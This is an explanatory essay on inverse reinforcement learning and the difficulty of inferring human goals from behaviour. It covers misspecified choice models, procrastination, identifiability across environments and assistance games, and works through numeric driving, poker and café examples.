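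When many explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces any fitting explanation can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. With a few more lines, it can turn that policy into "wants nothing and turns right regardless", or into either of the explanations in which the driver cares only about the turn itself. The programs for these absurd explanations are therefore never much longer than the program for the simplest explanation. The program for a driver who wants to stay away from the station and is perfectly bad at it is only two minus signs longer than the program for a driver who wants to reach it.

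This shows that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible length, but not that the true one is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, arguing that a true account of a person would have to record the exact strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements about what is irrational vary between cultures, even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive them from behaviour.

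The conjecture is open to doubt because human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program that reproduces it may well compute what the person wants and then how they go about getting it. The absurd explanations built from the policy would then have to contain that program plus a few extra lines, so the true explanation would be slightly shorter. If each extra bit of length halves an explanation's prior probability, being just ten bits shorter would make the true explanation about 1,000 times as probable a priori as an absurd one. However, switching to another programming language can change the lengths by more than ten bits, so an observer can't rely on such a small difference.

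This defence also does not rule out the reversed explanation, in which both the planner and the reward are negated, because whether a program that maximises is shorter than one that minimises depends on the language it is written in. The double negation is dangerous because the helper discards the planner and keeps the reward, which still has the wrong sign. A double negation in physics is harmless, since both versions of a law make the same predictions.

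### Are modest assumptions enough?

People often agree about what someone else wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. The two researchers call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set will be enough.

Two modest assumptions narrow down what the driver could want. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, the driver can't want nothing, or want to avoid turning right, or want to stay away from the station. If people also want outcomes rather than particular movements, the driver doesn't turn right for its own sake, and getting to the station is the only candidate left.

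The same two assumptions fail to identify the goal in a poker hand that Armstrong and Mindermann describe in an appendix. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has them. In both cases she wants a particular outcome and acts sensibly on her beliefs. But the two rewards are exact opposites, so a helper that picks the wrong one will work against her.

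Modest assumptions thus rule out the absurd explanations but don't resolve the everyday confusion between what someone wants and what they believe. To settle it, the observer could look beyond Alice's call, either by examining how she reached her decision or by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards.

### Why unlimited data doesn't help

Paul Christiano made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He calls the problem "easy" because the observer has unlimited computing power and data about human behaviour. It is still hard because an observer meant to help must find a better policy than the one it learns from, which requires a model of human error. Even if it can predict every action, including the mistakes, its predictions don't show which actions are mistakes.

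Suppose a driver wrongly believes that the left-hand road to the station is the quicker one, and takes it nine mornings out of ten. An observer who assumes that the driver knows the true times has to find some other attraction on that road, such as the hospital. Let $h$ be the value of passing it, in minutes. With $\beta=1$, the observer solves

$$(-6+h)-(-4)=\log 9\approx 2.2$$

and gets $h\approx 4.2$. After ten mornings, the margin of error is about 2 minutes either way. After a thousand, it is about 0.2. The extra data has made the observer almost certain that this driver would give up four minutes a day to see a hospital.

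### When the choice model is wrong

A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters describes what happens. Steinhardt and Evans (2017) collected cases in which a misspecified model of a person leads to a wrong inference about their values. In one, the observer sees only what someone types on a laptop, and that person keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords. Models of rational choice seldom allow for forgetting, so the observer may infer that the person enjoys resetting passwords.

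Procrastination is another case. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and she does it on the last. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, because waiting gains nothing. Steinhardt and Evans set the effort at 1 unit and had two observers infer the value of finishing. One assumed that Alice chose rationally apart from softmax noise. After six days of waiting, this observer was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished after all, it attributed all her choices to noise and returned to roughly its estimate from before the first day.

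The other observer allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value people place on something falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then much more slowly. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1+d$, and the reward, worth 2.4 units, arrives the day after she does the work.

| Alice's plan | Effort, as she feels it today | Reward, as she feels it today | Total |
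|---|---|---|---|
| Work today | −1 | 2.4 / 2 = 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Work tomorrow | −1 / 2 = −0.5 | 2.4 / 3 = 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Never work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each morning, working tomorrow looks slightly better to her than working today, so she waits. On the last day, the only alternative is never doing the work, so she does it. Her delay makes her look like someone who hardly cares, although the reward is more than twice the effort. The observer who allowed for this kind of discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

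Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person likes boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. An observer who understands the goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it might misjudge two days and score 98 per cent. Selecting models by predictive accuracy would favour the first observer's explanation, and so would counting visits. Steinhardt and Evans concede that the way the person does the work may reveal the goal, but warn against relying on this, because for years the language models that best predicted the next word did not represent the tree structure that linguists find in sentences.

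The available data makes this problem worse. A website may record that a student reads course notes nearly every day, but it will seldom record the exam the student is preparing for.

### Which errors are harmless

No model of human choice will ever be exact, so it matters which errors in the model still allow a sound inference. Skalse and Abate worked this out for the three usual choice models, assuming the observer has unlimited data.

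| Choice model the observer assumes | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still rank all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best action | None | None |
| Softmax | Any, if the person takes the best action most often in every state | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The softmax model is therefore much safer than the strict one. Suppose a driver turns right on 60 per cent of mornings, for reasons unrelated to a softmax rule, and the right-hand road is 2 minutes faster. An observer who assumes $\beta=1$ will estimate that it is only 0.4 minutes faster. A car that acts on this estimate will still take the better road, but if that road had a small toll, the car might wrongly avoid it because the estimated saving is too small.

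The condition in the table separates random mistakes from systematic ones. Someone who errs at random still takes the best action most often, but the driver who is wrong about the left-hand road doesn't, and neither does Alice, who waits eight days out of nine. The condition has to hold in every state, so a consistent error in even one state breaks the guarantee.

Skalse and Abate also prove that all three models need the right dynamics and discount factor. They found the second requirement surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily. However, they write that the discount factor does not affect which policies are best when rewards are attached to a single transition, and goal inference uses rewards close to this kind.

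If every action has one certain outcome, a traveller rewarded only for reaching the goal should take the shortest route at any discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If outcomes are uncertain, the best route can depend on $\gamma$. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, and a shortcut gets there in one step half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end, while the safe road always takes ten steps. At $\gamma=0.9$, the shortcut is worth 0.45 and the safe road 0.35. At $\gamma=0.99$, they are worth 0.50 and 0.90. A traveller who discounts at 0.9 will take the shortcut, and an observer who assumes 0.99 will count this as evidence that the traveller wanted to go somewhere else.

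These theorems require exactly the right best policies, so they don't show how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, and experiments give some support for this. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a study by Chan and colleagues that tried many models of human bias. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The paper also cites work in which a mistake about the options open to the person was sometimes catastrophic. (A mild example is assuming that a wheelchair user who detours to a ramp could have taken the stairs.) It reports that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the choice model itself from data and ran into serious practical difficulties.

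### Watching in more than one world

The roadworks changed the road but not the driver's preferences, so they could separate a driver who dislikes every minute of driving from one who dislikes a particular stretch of road. Several researchers have turned this idea into a method. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments. If the observer can set up any dynamics on the same states and actions, the reward can be recovered as fully as theory allows with a small number of experiments that grows only logarithmically.

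An observer who can't redesign the roads may still find two suitable situations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. They prove that observing this demonstrator in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. Roadworks that delay both roads by five minutes would not be a sufficient change, because the difference would still be 2 minutes and the two drivers would still behave alike. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition that is necessary and sufficient for a set of environments to be different enough.

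These results assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator chooses and that the same reward applies throughout. They remove the ambiguity between rewards, but the observer still can't tell whether a choice reflects a preference or a mistake. If roadworks slowed traffic on the right-hand road, the driver who is wrong about the left-hand road and a driver who likes passing the hospital would both still turn left.

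### Declaring how wrong a demonstrator may be

An observer can also do without a detailed choice model and keep every reward that fits the behaviour. These rewards form the *feasible set*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, somebody declares a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far the demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible. The observer keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit.

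Suppose someone in a canteen chooses soup nine days in ten and salad on the tenth. Suppose also that the two rewards add up to 1, and that the diner loses at most 0.05 per meal on average by not always choosing the better dish. If soup is better, the average loss is a tenth of the difference between the rewards, so the difference can't exceed 0.5. If salad is better, the average loss is nine tenths of the difference, so the difference can't exceed 0.056. The reward for soup must therefore lie between 0.47 and 0.75. This range includes equal rewards, which would explain any choice. The method needs another rule to pick one value from the range.

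Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that enough imperfect demonstrators can narrow it to rewards under which the ideal behaviour is best or nearly best, even if no demonstrator comes close to behaving ideally. This requires the demonstrators to make different mistakes and the declared limits to be tight. They also constructed datasets on which maximum entropy IRL stays wrong by a fixed amount while the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. They attribute the persistent error to fitting a likelihood, which tends to give higher rewards to whatever the demonstrators did most often. They report that tests in a grid world and in training a language model agreed with the theory.

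The proofs assume that the declared limits never exclude the true reward. If the soup is really worth 0.9 and the salad 0.1, the diner loses 0.08 per meal, so a limit of 0.05 would exclude the true reward. The observer can't work out the right limit from the record, because the loss depends on the reward they are trying to infer. The limit is therefore a normative assumption in the sense of Armstrong and Mindermann. It is at least a modest one, and whoever makes it has to state it as a number that others can dispute.

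A helper that has found a feasible set of rewards still has to decide how to act. Lazzati and Metelli point out that picking any reward from the set works only with luck, while preparing for the worst reward in it can make the helper too cautious, so they plan with an average.

### Inferring beliefs as well

Economists have inferred preferences from sequences of choices for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their methods and IRL, and describes how both fields assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Economists explain choices that look random differently, by supposing that the person always takes the best action but knows things that the observer doesn't. A left turn at the crossroads may be the right decision for a driver who has just heard a traffic report. The formula is the same softmax, so the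 choices can't show whether the driver made a mistake or had better information.

The method works on a large scale when people's beliefs are roughly accurate, and commuters know their roads well. Rawat and Rust report that researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Recommending good routes also doesn't require the observer to identify what drivers truly want. An inferred goal is enough if it leads to routes they like.

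When a person's beliefs may be wrong, the observer has to infer them along with what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. Suppose the person is equally likely to want a coffee or just a walk. Someone who just wants a walk would take this route 10 per cent of the time. Someone who wants coffee would go there if they thought the café was open, but only 1 per cent of the time if they knew it was closed.

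| Coffee drinkers who wrongly think it is open | Odds |
|---|---|
| None (the observer assumes full knowledge) | 10 to 1 for a walk |
| 5% | 1.7 to 1 for a walk |
| 20% | 2.1 to 1 for coffee |

The conclusion depends on how common the false belief is, which we can't learn from the walk itself. Later behaviour may help. A person who tries the door handle almost certainly wanted coffee. A road sign showing the true times would also distinguish the driver who misjudged the left-hand road from the one who likes passing the hospital, because it would change what the driver believes without changing either road.

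### A helper that stays uncertain

A helper does not need to settle every doubt before it acts. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, also known as an *assistance game*. The person and the machine act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that this lets the person actively help resolve the machine's uncertainty. The machine has a reason to ask, or to wait and watch, whenever what it learns could change what it does.

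Suppose a self-driving taxi assigns a 90 per cent probability to its passenger wanting the station and 10 per cent to the hospital. Going to the wrong place wastes ten minutes, and asking takes half a minute. Setting off without asking wastes one minute on average, so the taxi should ask unless the probability of one destination is above 95 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the passenger always answers correctly. If one answer in twenty is wrong, perhaps because the taxi mishears, asking also loses 1 minute on average, half a minute for the question and half a minute for the occasional wrong trip, so the taxi gains nothing by asking. An assistance game therefore still needs a model of how people behave, including how they answer questions. It also needs a complete list of possible goals. If the passenger wants the airport but the taxi considers only the station and the hospital, every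 answer will make it more confident in one of those two wrong destinations.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that the original proposal covers only a single environment, where different rewards can still fit everything the person does. If a taxi asks "the station?" each morning, someone who wants to catch a train and someone who wants to get to the office will both say "yes". The paper suggests combining assistance with a series of different tasks. One morning with a rail strike might be enough to distinguish the two goals, if the taxi still treats the office as a possibility and asks again.
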